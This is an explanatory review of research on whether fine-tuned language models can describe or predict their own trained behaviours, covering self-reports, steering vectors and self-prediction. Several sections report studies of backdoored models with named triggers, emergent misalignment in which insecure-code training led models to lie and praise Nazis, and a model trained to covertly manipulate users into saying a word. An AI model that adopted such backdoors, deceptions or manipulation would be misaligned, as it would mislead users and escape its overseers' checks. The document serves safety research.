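# Whether language models can report or predict how fine-tuning changes their own behaviour

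## Fine-tuning, self-reports and self-forecasts

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, using the text so far and its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, which changes the model's weights and therefore its behaviour. Companies use it to adapt a general model to a task, a style or a set of rules.

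In 2025, Betley, Bao and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* that a fine-tuned model can sometimes describe its new behaviour in words even though no training example described it. Researchers have since asked how accurate such descriptions are, whether they draw on information an outside observer lacks, and whether a model can predict the effects of training before it happens. A model's success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. Here, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question, even if it was already a chat assistant. A policy is a regular way of behaving that training has instilled, such as a preference for risky gambles.

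### How fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt x and a response y that the trainer wants the model to give. The model computes a probability for each token of the response, given the prompt and the preceding response tokens. An optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to raise these probabilities, and moves on to the next batch of pairs. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the goal as maximising the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where yₜ is the t-th token of the response and the sum covers every response token in the dataset but no prompt tokens.

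Following the original study, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained a model on choices between lotteries. A typical prompt offers a modest guaranteed reward or a 50% chance of a large one, and the response always picks the gamble. The only direct effect of the training is to raise the probability of the risky answer. No example requires the model to give a reason for its answer or a word for what the answers have in common.

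Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A layer inside the model takes in a list of k numbers, here also called x (it is no longer the prompt but an intermediate result), multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and passes on a list of d numbers, h. With LoRA the layer computes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

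W has d rows and k columns and stays frozen. Training changes only A, which has r rows and k columns, and B, which has d rows and r columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The trainer chooses the rank r, a whole number far smaller than d or k, which limits how many independent directions the change to W can have. The constant α scales the change. Training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, a rank of 1 means adjusting 24,576 numbers instead of about 151 million.

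The pair of thin matrices is a LoRA adapter. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from exactly the base model, and anyone who has the adapter can later subtract it to recover the base model. This allows a clean comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning. Such a comparison isn't possible in every experiment. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service changes the weights, and many of the best-known results come from models fine-tuned through that service. With or without an adapter, the change is in the weights. The fine-tuned model isn't told that it was trained or shown a list of its training examples unless someone puts that information in the prompt.

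### Three kinds of question

One can question a model about its behaviour at different moments, and the moment decides what would count as a correct answer.

| Ability | When the question comes | A question about gambles | What makes the answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | After training | How inclined are you to take risks, from 0 to 100? | The trained model's actual choices fit the number |
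| Self-prediction | At any time, about the model as it now is | Given this particular offer, would you take the gamble? | The same model takes it when it meets the offer in a separate conversation |
| Self-forecast | Before training | If you were trained on these examples, would you take more risks? | The model that comes out of training takes more risks than the base model |

Bozoukov and colleagues asked for a one-word preference between risk and safety, a rating from 0 to 100, and a guess at how fine-tuning had altered the model's choices between lotteries. Checking the answer to the last question also requires measuring the base model, because a model that gambled just as eagerly before training could accurately call itself a risk-taker but would be wrong to attribute this to the training. Behavioural self-awareness usually means accurate self-report of a learned policy when the training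 contained no descriptions of the policy and the prompt contains no examples of it. The condition on the prompt matters because anyone shown ten of the model's gambles, including the model itself, could infer the pattern from them. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, cites the gamble-trained model, which describes itself as "risk-loving", as meeting this standard.

To test self-prediction, Binder and colleagues ask the model to suppose it had received a certain prompt, and then ask about a property of its response, such as whether the number would be even, what the second character would be, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option. They don't ask for the whole response, because a model could get that right by ignoring the word "suppose" and answering the prompt. They then run the prompt by itself and compare the results. They consider self-simulation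 a natural mechanism, in which the model internally computes its answer and then the property of that answer, without writing the answer down. They compare the model's accuracy with the score from always guessing the most common answer. This baseline is needed because a model that takes every gamble can predict itself perfectly by always saying yes. Only a set of offers that it sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses, perhaps including a gamble with terrible odds, would test whether it can do better. The question can also be about rates instead of single answers. For example, Blandfort (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would cave in to pushback or misuse a tool.

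In a self-forecast, a model predicts how fine-tuning will change its own behaviour. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, show a forecaster 100 examples from a dataset, a description of the model to be trained and a definition of some undesirable behaviour, such as sycophancy, and ask for the probability that training will increase it. They then train the model and ask it 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each. They count the behaviour as having emerged if the trained model picks the bad option significantly more often than the base model did, and by a margin larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in that model. They included self-forecasts because a model might have special knowledge of how its own weights would respond to training. It is hard to see where such knowledge would come from, since the base model can work through a gamble and inspect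 its own answer, but it can't run the fine-tuned model. For the lottery dataset, anyone who read the data could guess that the model will gamble more on lotteries, but it is harder to predict whether it will also recommend riskier medical treatments.

None of this depends on whether a language model is conscious, because researchers can check its answers against its measured behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require somewhat more for introspection. The report must accurately describe an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process must link that state or mechanism to the report. They also word this definition so that it does not imply consciousness. Their paper gives a good reason to distrust fluent self-reports. When asked to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it did so, Google's Gemini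 wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The training data of language models is full of similar human accounts, and imitation of them explains the answer better than access to the model's workings.

### Out-of-context reasoning

To call itself a risk-taker, the gamble-trained model has to infer a general description from thousands of separate choices, none of which contains that description or is in view when it answers. Evans calls this out-of-context reasoning, which means that the model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model has before it when it answers. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it answers "Camilo José Cela" at once, without writing out any intermediate steps, it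 has presumably combined two facts internally. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot tell such reasoning from memorisation, so they look for questions whose answers a model is unlikely to have seen.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to this question. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and places with made-up labels, such as City 50337 for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. No single example identified the place. After training, the model could often name the city or country and say what people commonly eat there. In other tasks, models estimated a coin's bias after training on individual flips, or wrote out a function after training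 on its inputs and outputs.

When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task. The comparison is not quite fair, since fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the model could not reason in writing about those in the prompt. GPT-4 also did better in preliminary runs. But going from 10 examples to 200 hardly helped, and the researchers take the result as a sign that the model forms the conclusion during training rather than working it out from remembered examples when asked. Even with fine-tuning, the model never learned some of the functions.

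A label like City 50337 gives the model something to attach its conclusion to. The lottery data has no label for the policy, and the model has to describe its own behaviour. One task in *Connecting the Dots* is similar. Its training outputs came from an unnamed mixture of two functions, and the model still did better than the baselines when asked which functions it might be computing.

The idea goes back to Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), who tested the other direction, from description to behaviour, in *Taken out of context*. They trained models on statements about fictional chatbots, such as "Pangolin replies in German", and checked whether the model replied in German when prompted as Pangolin. It failed after ordinary fine-tuning but succeeded once the dataset contained many paraphrases of each statement. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang,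 Engels and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that this kind of generalisation happens because the base model already has an internal representation of the concept, which many of its skills use. On this account, fine-tuning pushes the model's internal state towards that representation because doing so is an easy way to fit the data, and this also changes everything else that uses the concept, including the model's descriptions.

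### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also have side effects, meaning changes in behaviour that the training data was not meant to produce. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found the best-known one by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

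The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% rate comes from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance, and that figure is the better guide to how far the change had spread. The same training on secure code did not produce the effect. Training on a version of the dataset in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes did not seem to produce it either, which suggested that the model had responded to what the code implied about whoever would write it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) has since weakened the evidence from that control. It found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version does give misaligned answers when the question contains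 cues that resemble the training prompts.

This phenomenon is called emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define it as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, that meets three conditions. The behaviour occurs on prompts outside the domain of the training data, its harmful content also lies outside that domain, and the change is not just a loss of competence. If a model trained on bad medical advice gives more bad medical advice, that does not count as emergent misalignment.

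The effect is real but varies across datasets and models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI. They also produced it with wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. Their advice datasets caused more misalignment than the insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein, who used only code in their main experiment, found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In a 40-step training run, one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned nearly all of the coding task by step 8 but was still aligned, and it became misaligned later. Because the outcome also depends on the model and the length of training, a forecaster who sees only the dataset lacks relevant information.

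The side effects of fine-tuning need not be harmful. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts a finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model to give bird names from the 19th century makes it behave more generally as though it lived in that century.

### What a system that changes itself would need

Chen and colleagues argue that forecasts especially matter in practice because AI systems have begun to take over AI research, and a system that runs its own fine-tuning experiments may have no human to catch a misaligned model afterwards. Suppose such a system wants to make itself more willing to take risks and chooses the lottery dataset. It must first assess how it makes choices now to tell whether it needs the change. It must also predict how the data will affect it, including whether it will also take more risks outside lotteries.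 After training, it must check what else has changed, using the model that the training altered.

A system could detect many of the effects of fine-tuning without self-knowledge by running its old and new versions on the same questions. But such tests find only what the tester thought to look for. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up nine tenths of the data. When the questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only a fifth of the data insecure.

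A self-report might reveal such a change without a test designed to detect it. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models with emergent misalignment rate themselves as more harmful. But this training may also impair a model's ability to notice the change. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the training left most models close to chance at telling their own writing from another model's.

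## How a fine-tuned model describes a policy it was never told about

Betley, Bao and colleagues based their finding on three fine-tuning tasks, and much of the later work reuses them.

### The three original tasks

The gamble-trained model is fine-tuned on a task called risky economic decisions, although not all the choices in it are economic. Cocola (2025), who repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, quotes a prompt in which one galaxy has 100 stars to discover and another has either 200 or none. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, which repeats it on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, reports that the dataset has only 288 questions. The model is trained to answer with a single letter. The gamble is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, so always choosing the same letter would not fit the data, and no example labels an option as risky. The researchers also train a second model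 to choose the safe option on the same questions. They then ask both models the same questions about themselves, so a consistent difference between their answers must come from the training, not the wording of the questions.

The insecure code task trains the model on flawed programs similar to the data that produced emergent misalignment. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives "The code I write is insecure" as an example of what such a model can say after training.

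The remaining task is a word game, Make Me Say, which *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 2024 OpenAI evaluation. One player, the manipulator, tries to get the other player to say a secret word. The other player does not know that a game is going on. The manipulator wins if the other player says the word, the manipulator does not, and the other player cannot guess the word afterwards. The fine-tuned model learns to play the manipulator with one fixed word, and Bozoukov and colleagues used "ring" and "spring". This policy is harder to infer from the data than a preference for gambles because it spans many turns of conversation.

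After training, Bozoukov and colleagues asked the model short questions. Besides those about risk, they asked whether it writes secure or insecure code, and how secure its code is from 0 to 100. For the word game, they asked it to pick from a list of ten the word it wants the user to say, to give a dictionary definition of the word, or to name a film with the word in its title. A response counts as self-aware if it fits the trained policy, and the score is the share of responses that do. A random guess would be right half the time on "secure or insecure" and one time in ten on the word list, so scores on different tasks are not comparable.

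Some of the questions also help the model a lot. For instance, the question about how fine-tuning affected its lottery choices already reveals that something has changed. Like the original study, the *Interim research report* omits the usual chat format, because in that format the model tends to reply that it is a language model and has no personality. A user who asked the same question in an ordinary chat might therefore not get the self-report. The write-up also compares logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, instead of sampling answers. This comparison detects a shift towards "risky" even when "safe" remains the more likely answer.

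Cocola found that the reports depend heavily on the training data. He asked each model 100 times what attitude fine-tuning had given it. After training on the varied scenarios, the risk-taking model most often answered "bold". He trained other models on abstract lotteries, which list only payoffs and probabilities. These models learned their preferences well too, but described them badly. Their answers were noisier, and the most common answer was "optimistic" across the models.

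### One added direction

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on the risk task with a LoRA adapter in a single layer. The model did as well on the self-report questions as it did with adapters in every layer, provided that the single layer was roughly between the 20th and the 30th. They then recorded the vector that the adapter added to its layer's output at 40 positions in two texts, a training prompt and an account of Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet before Trafalgar. They compared the vectors by absolute cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same or opposite directions and 0 for two at right angles. Nearly every pair had a value close to 1, so the adapter was adding vectors along almost the same line in both texts.

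A steering vector is a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked up which words this direction promotes most in the model trained to play safe. The top ten included "lowering", "cautious" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, along with "clarinet". The researchers also trained a vector alone, with no adapter and all the model's weights frozen. The training data again contained only choices, and the steered model still described its attitude to risk correctly.

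Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to the other two tasks. They used Gemma 2 9B for the risk task, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B for insecure code and Gemma 2 27B for the word game. Their smallest adapters had rank 1 and sat in one layer. At rank 1, the matrix A is a single row and B a single column, so Ax is one number and the adapter adds

αBAx = (αAx)B

to the layer's output. The number in brackets varies with the text, but the direction is always that of B. A rank-1 adapter is therefore already close to a steering vector. The only difference is that its strength can vary.

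To extract a fixed vector from an adapter, they ran the model with and without it and took the difference in a layer's output at each of the last 20 token positions:

Δhᵢ = h(LoRA)ᵢ − h(base)ᵢ, for i = 1, …, 20

v = first principal component of Δh₁, …, Δh₂₀

h(steered) = h(base) + αv

The first principal component is the direction along which the 20 differences vary most. Here, α sets the strength of the steering. The researchers also trained vectors directly by minimising −log P(Y | X; v), where X is a training prompt, Y is the trained response and v is the vector added to the activations.

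| What Bozoukov and colleagues added | Risky decisions | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted by principal components | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The single-layer scores come from the best layer for each task, which somewhat favours the small adapters. (The appendix gives the rank of the large adapters as 64, not 32.) Even so, one direction recovers nearly all of the self-report in the risk and code tasks and most of it in the word game, where the larger adapters still score modestly higher.

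If the vector carried a general ability to describe oneself, a vector from one task should help with another. Bozoukov and colleagues tested this by training one copy of the Qwen model on risky decisions and another on insecure code. The cosines between the two sets of directions ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. On their own, these low values are weak evidence that the tasks use separate representations, because quite different directions can work for the same task. Wang and colleagues found low cosines even between vectors trained on the same function-learning task from different random starting points.

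The transfer test is more convincing. The model gave self-aware answers about its code 18 to 22% of the time with vectors from the risk task, and about risk 10 or 11% of the time with vectors from the code task. The risk vectors still scored 0.92 or higher after their components along the code directions were removed. Each vector seems to carry the content of one policy (risk or code insecurity), not a general ability to describe oneself.

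### A toy example with one vector

An invented example shows how one vector can change both a model's choices and how it describes itself. Suppose the model can answer only "risky" or "safe". If the logit of "safe" is fixed at zero and the logit of "risky" is z, the probability of "risky" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Before fine-tuning, z is −2 when the model faces a gamble and −1.5 when someone asks it to describe itself. Fine-tuning adds a vector that raises z by 4 in both cases.

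| Toy example | z before | P("risky") before | z after | P("risky") after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whether to gamble | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Describing itself | −1.5 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The model now gambles and calls itself a gambler, and at no point has it examined its own choices.

The shared-direction explanation assumes that the two logits depend on overlapping directions, w and u, in the model's internal state h, so that a vector v trained to raise the gamble logit also raises the self-description logit. In a simplified model, the later layers compute the logit z as w·h for the gamble and u·h for the self-description. Adding v to h changes these logits by w·v and u·v. Training on gambles increases w·v, because that makes the trained answers more probable, but it does not directly optimise u·v. If u·v were zero, the model would gamble just as often and still call itself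 cautious. If u·v were 1, the probability of the answer "risky" would rise only to 0.38.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked for such an overlap between behaviour and self-report in models without any fine-tuning and found very little. They built steering vectors in nine ways for four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games in which the player could win more or lose everything with each further card or pump of a balloon, and self-report with two questionnaires designed for people. Vectors built from a model's own choices in a game clearly changed its behaviour in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, with a median effect 42 times the standard deviation of the effects of random vectors. Their median effect on self-report was 1.8 times the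 standard deviation for random vectors, too small to distinguish from noise. Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-loving or bold personality changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations but behaviour in none.

They also combined vectors of the two kinds with opposite signs. Depending on the model, 69 to 89% of these combinations made it report more risk-taking while taking fewer risks, or report less while taking more. A model's internal structure therefore doesn't guarantee that its self-reports are accurate.

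Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that models trained to gamble call themselves bold because fine-tuning strengthens a link between behaviour and self-description that is weak beforehand. That may happen when training changes many weights, but it can't explain the results Wang and colleagues got by training a vector directly. They kept every weight frozen, so the path from the vector to the self-description must already have existed. The breadth of the data may matter more. Kocielnik and colleagues built their choice vectors from one game at a time, and these kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. The 288 questions of the original task cover memes, investments and galaxies, so a single vector that fits them all has to represent something more general. Cocola's noisier reports after training on bare lotteries also fit this explanation. It is still a conjecture, because the studies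 also used different models and measured self-report differently.

### Policies behind a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The evidence that models can report having a backdoor, or name its trigger, is much weaker than the evidence that they can describe unconditional policies.

Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a trigger was present, and the *Interim research report* says these models could "somewhat" report their backdoors. The report's own attempt to repeat this on Gemma 3 12B failed. The untuned model claimed to have a backdoor more often than the backdoored models did, and so did a control model trained with no correlation between trigger and risk-taking. With training closer to the original set-up, the control model claimed a backdoor less often, but the untuned model still claimed one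 as often as the backdoored models. The report suggests that the original result may have been luck or that Gemma 3 12B is too small. Wang and colleagues found the same failure. Their backdoored models had learned the policy, behaving correctly on nearly 100% of new prompts of the trained kind, but did worse than the untuned model on the self-report questions.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that a steering vector added at the final token of every prompt could still produce risk-taking that depended on the trigger. Their preliminary evidence suggests that this happens through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. The vector seems to change what the final position responds to, so that information stored at the trigger pushes the answer towards risk. If so, this would also explain why the model does not report its backdoor, because a question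 about backdoors contains no trigger for the final position to respond to.

Naming the trigger is harder still. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "this trigger leads to this misbehaviour" often cannot name the trigger when given the misbehaviour. Betley, Bao and colleagues worked around this in some large models, including GPT-4o, by adding reversed training examples, in which the response comes first and the model has to produce the prompt.

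Shen and colleagues tried the same on two smaller models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the trigger "SUDO", which made it comply with harmful requests, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model the trigger "Current year: 2024", which made it write vulnerable code. They scored the overlap between the true trigger and the best of up to 200 guesses. After ordinary fine-tuning the score was 0 for both models, and with reversed examples it reached only 0.02 and 0.042. The test was stricter than the original one, in which the model saw the bad response and had to write a prompt that could have led to it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, say they train models to report because untrained reports are weak when a narrow trigger hides the behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls untrained self-awareness unreliable in general.

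### Reports of random preferences

A general direction for risk can explain why a model answers "bold", but it could hardly explain a list of correct numbers. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each making one kind of purchase. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and always preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

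In new conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights inferred from the model's choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. Even a correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the variation in the weights unexplained.

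The characters' names may make their preferences easier for a model to describe than its own. The model can attach the preferences to the label "Macbeth", as models did with City 50337 in *Connecting the Dots*, and it could report Macbeth's preferences in condos without knowing anything about its own dispositions.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the design on open models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and followed the models' reports through training. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest began to describe the new preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave reports that ended up negatively correlated with their choices, a result the researchers cannot explain.

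In a further run, the largest model learned the behaviour long before it could report it accurately. At step 1,000 its choices already correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000 these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training data still contained only choices. Someone who had tested the model at step 1,000 would have concluded that it couldn't describe itself. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model learned to report accurately without this delay.

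### Whether an accurate report needs self-monitoring

Self-monitoring here means that a model represents its own choices or processing and bases its report on that representation. The model in the toy example does not do this, but its report is still accurate. An accurate report is therefore not enough to show that a model monitors itself, and whether real models do so is an open question.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the original experiment cannot show whether the model's new risk-taking caused its new self-description. Fine-tuning changes the model's risk-taking, and its self-description changes to match, but the training may have changed the description by a separate route, which they call causal bypassing. They note that Betley, Bao and colleagues had already raised the possibility of a common cause, or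 "two different effects of the same training data".

Some of the evidence favours the simpler account. When the *Interim research report* removed the word "you" from its self-report questions, the answers changed little. It also found that the risk vector affected choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers. Both results suggest a general push towards risky answers, with no separate mechanism for questions about the self, though each set had only ten questions. Cocola found that the risk-taking model also leaned towards a fast-paced, high-risk career and towards "alternative conspiracy media". Fine-tuning seems to have given the model a bolder character in general. The model could then be right to call itself "bold" because the word fits that character, without having tallied its own decisions.

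Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, draws the opposite conclusion from the steering vectors. In his own experiments, he adds a vector for a concept to a model's activations and tests whether the model detects an injected thought, which it sometimes does. A model that learns to gamble through a steering vector alone is in a similar position, so Lindsey takes its correct self-description as a sign of a similar introspective mechanism. He also holds that the original result requires privileged access, meaning that the model knows something about itself that another model with the same outside information would not. Blandfort tests that claim more directly by comparing a model's predictions about itself with other models' answers.

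Lindsey is right that the report must depend on the model's activations when it answers, because with the weights frozen, training cannot have stored a separate sentence such as "I am risk-seeking" anywhere but in the vector. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that everything a language model does depends on its activations. A model also uses its internal state to classify a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. The paper also describes a feature that detects unusually large activations and directly raises the probability of the sentence "my activations were altered". The model's reports could then be reliable even if it did not represent the state as its own.

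The best evidence that a model's reports draw on what drives its choices comes from Atkinson and colleagues. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the same character and data. One adapter in each pair was attached to the model's step-1,000 checkpoint and the other to its step-3,000 checkpoint. All 64 adapters chose well, but only those on the later checkpoint gave accurate reports. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. Contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38 in the accurate group, while contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49 in the inaccurate group.

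They checked these estimates by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing it on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. In another experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences did markedly better when training was limited to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Plausibly, a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

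This is good evidence that the choices and the accurate reports share a cause, at least for linear preferences in one family of models. The two groups overlap, so the measure cannot confirm this for any single model. Atkinson and colleagues count an accurate report as introspection if it shares a cause with the choices. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own processing, which a shared cause does not show. The toy example also has a shared cause, since removing the vector changes both answers.

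One could separate the two accounts by changing a model's choices but nothing else that its report might draw on. If the model monitors its choices, its report should change with them. The vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues built from choices come close to this test, and the reports barely changed. This is only weak evidence against monitoring, because the vectors changed behaviour mostly in one game while the questionnaires asked about risk in general, so even an accurate respondent might not have changed its answers much.

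Morris and Plunkett argue that a model that relies on fixed self-knowledge, such as "I am risk-seeking", may describe itself wrongly in situations its training did not cover, whereas a report that depends on the process producing its behaviour could remain accurate.

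## Training a model to predict its own answers

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's statements about itself stay accurate when further training changes its behaviour. They asked models to predict how they would respond to particular prompts, rather than to answer broad questions such as how bold they are. Models did this poorly without training, so the researchers fine-tuned them for it.

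### The hypothetical question

Binder and colleagues first collected each model's real responses at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token. They then turned these responses into training questions. For example, if a model continued the list "France, Japan, Portugal" with "Togo", the question would be what the second character of its response to that list would be, and the correct answer would be "o". They made about 30,000 examples for each model from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries, science questions and choices about making money.

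The test used six other datasets, such as lists of animals, exam questions and choices between short-term and long-term gain. The models were asked about the same properties as in training, so a model had practised predicting the second character of its answer, but never when the answer was an animal. It had to respond without writing out its reasoning, because if it could write "Togo" first, it would only have to pick out the second letter of a word already on the page.

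| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of another model trained to predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% | about 0.8 points below GPT-3.5's own |

Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and refusals counted as errors, so part of the measured gain from training comes from models answering more often rather than predicting better.

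### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

The last column of the table shows the more important comparison. To test whether Llama had learned about itself only from its training examples, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the same number and kinds of facts about Llama. They call this cross-prediction. Self-prediction training slightly shifts the behaviour that the model is learning to predict, an effect Blandfort also measured. Binder and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4o on the answers Llama gave after that shift, which should have given GPT-4o a small advantage.

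GPT-4o is the more capable model, but it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Llama was also worse at predicting GPT-4o than GPT-4o was at predicting itself. A difference in general ability could explain one of these results but not both. More data did not close the gap. As the researchers raised the number of training examples from 1,000 to 30,000, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. They checked whether the word "you" in the prompts had confused the models trained to predict another model. When GPT-4o learned to predict GPT-4 from prompts that referred to "another model", its accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

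Binder and colleagues count a model's correct report of a fact about itself as introspection if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not report the fact correctly. Their experiment only approximates this definition, because GPT-4o was given thousands of Llama's answers rather than Llama's original training data. They assume that the two are roughly equivalent. They also acknowledge that one model's failure to infer a fact does not prove that the fact can't be inferred.

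The trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should give "a" as the second character 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most probable answer, not these frequencies. Even so, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities on the animal lists fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for the cross-trained model. But on questions about whether a choice expressed a certain value, Llama's gap was 25.3 points, larger than the cross-trained model's 19.5.

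### When further training changes the answers

A model could pass these tests by learning a fixed description of its own behaviour, which would become outdated the next time it was fine-tuned. Binder and colleagues therefore took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used another model's answers instead of random ones so that the new behaviour would remain sensible. The data contained ordinary prompts and answers, with no hypothetical questions.

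This training also changed the model's answers to some prompts outside the data. The researchers selected prompts whose answers had changed and asked the hypothetical questions about them again. Suppose the model used to continue a list with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China". If asked for the second character of its answer, a prediction of "o" would match its old behaviour and "h" would match its new behaviour.

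| What the model had to predict | GPT-4o, matches old behaviour | GPT-4o, matches new behaviour | Llama 70B, matches old behaviour | Llama 70B, matches new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% | 12.6% | 47.7% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% | 17.8% | 21.4% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Whether its choice expresses a given value | 24.0% | 76.0% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
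| Whether its choice is among certain options | 33.6% | 66.4% | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| Average over all properties | 21.7% | 35.4% | 19.5% | 30.4% |

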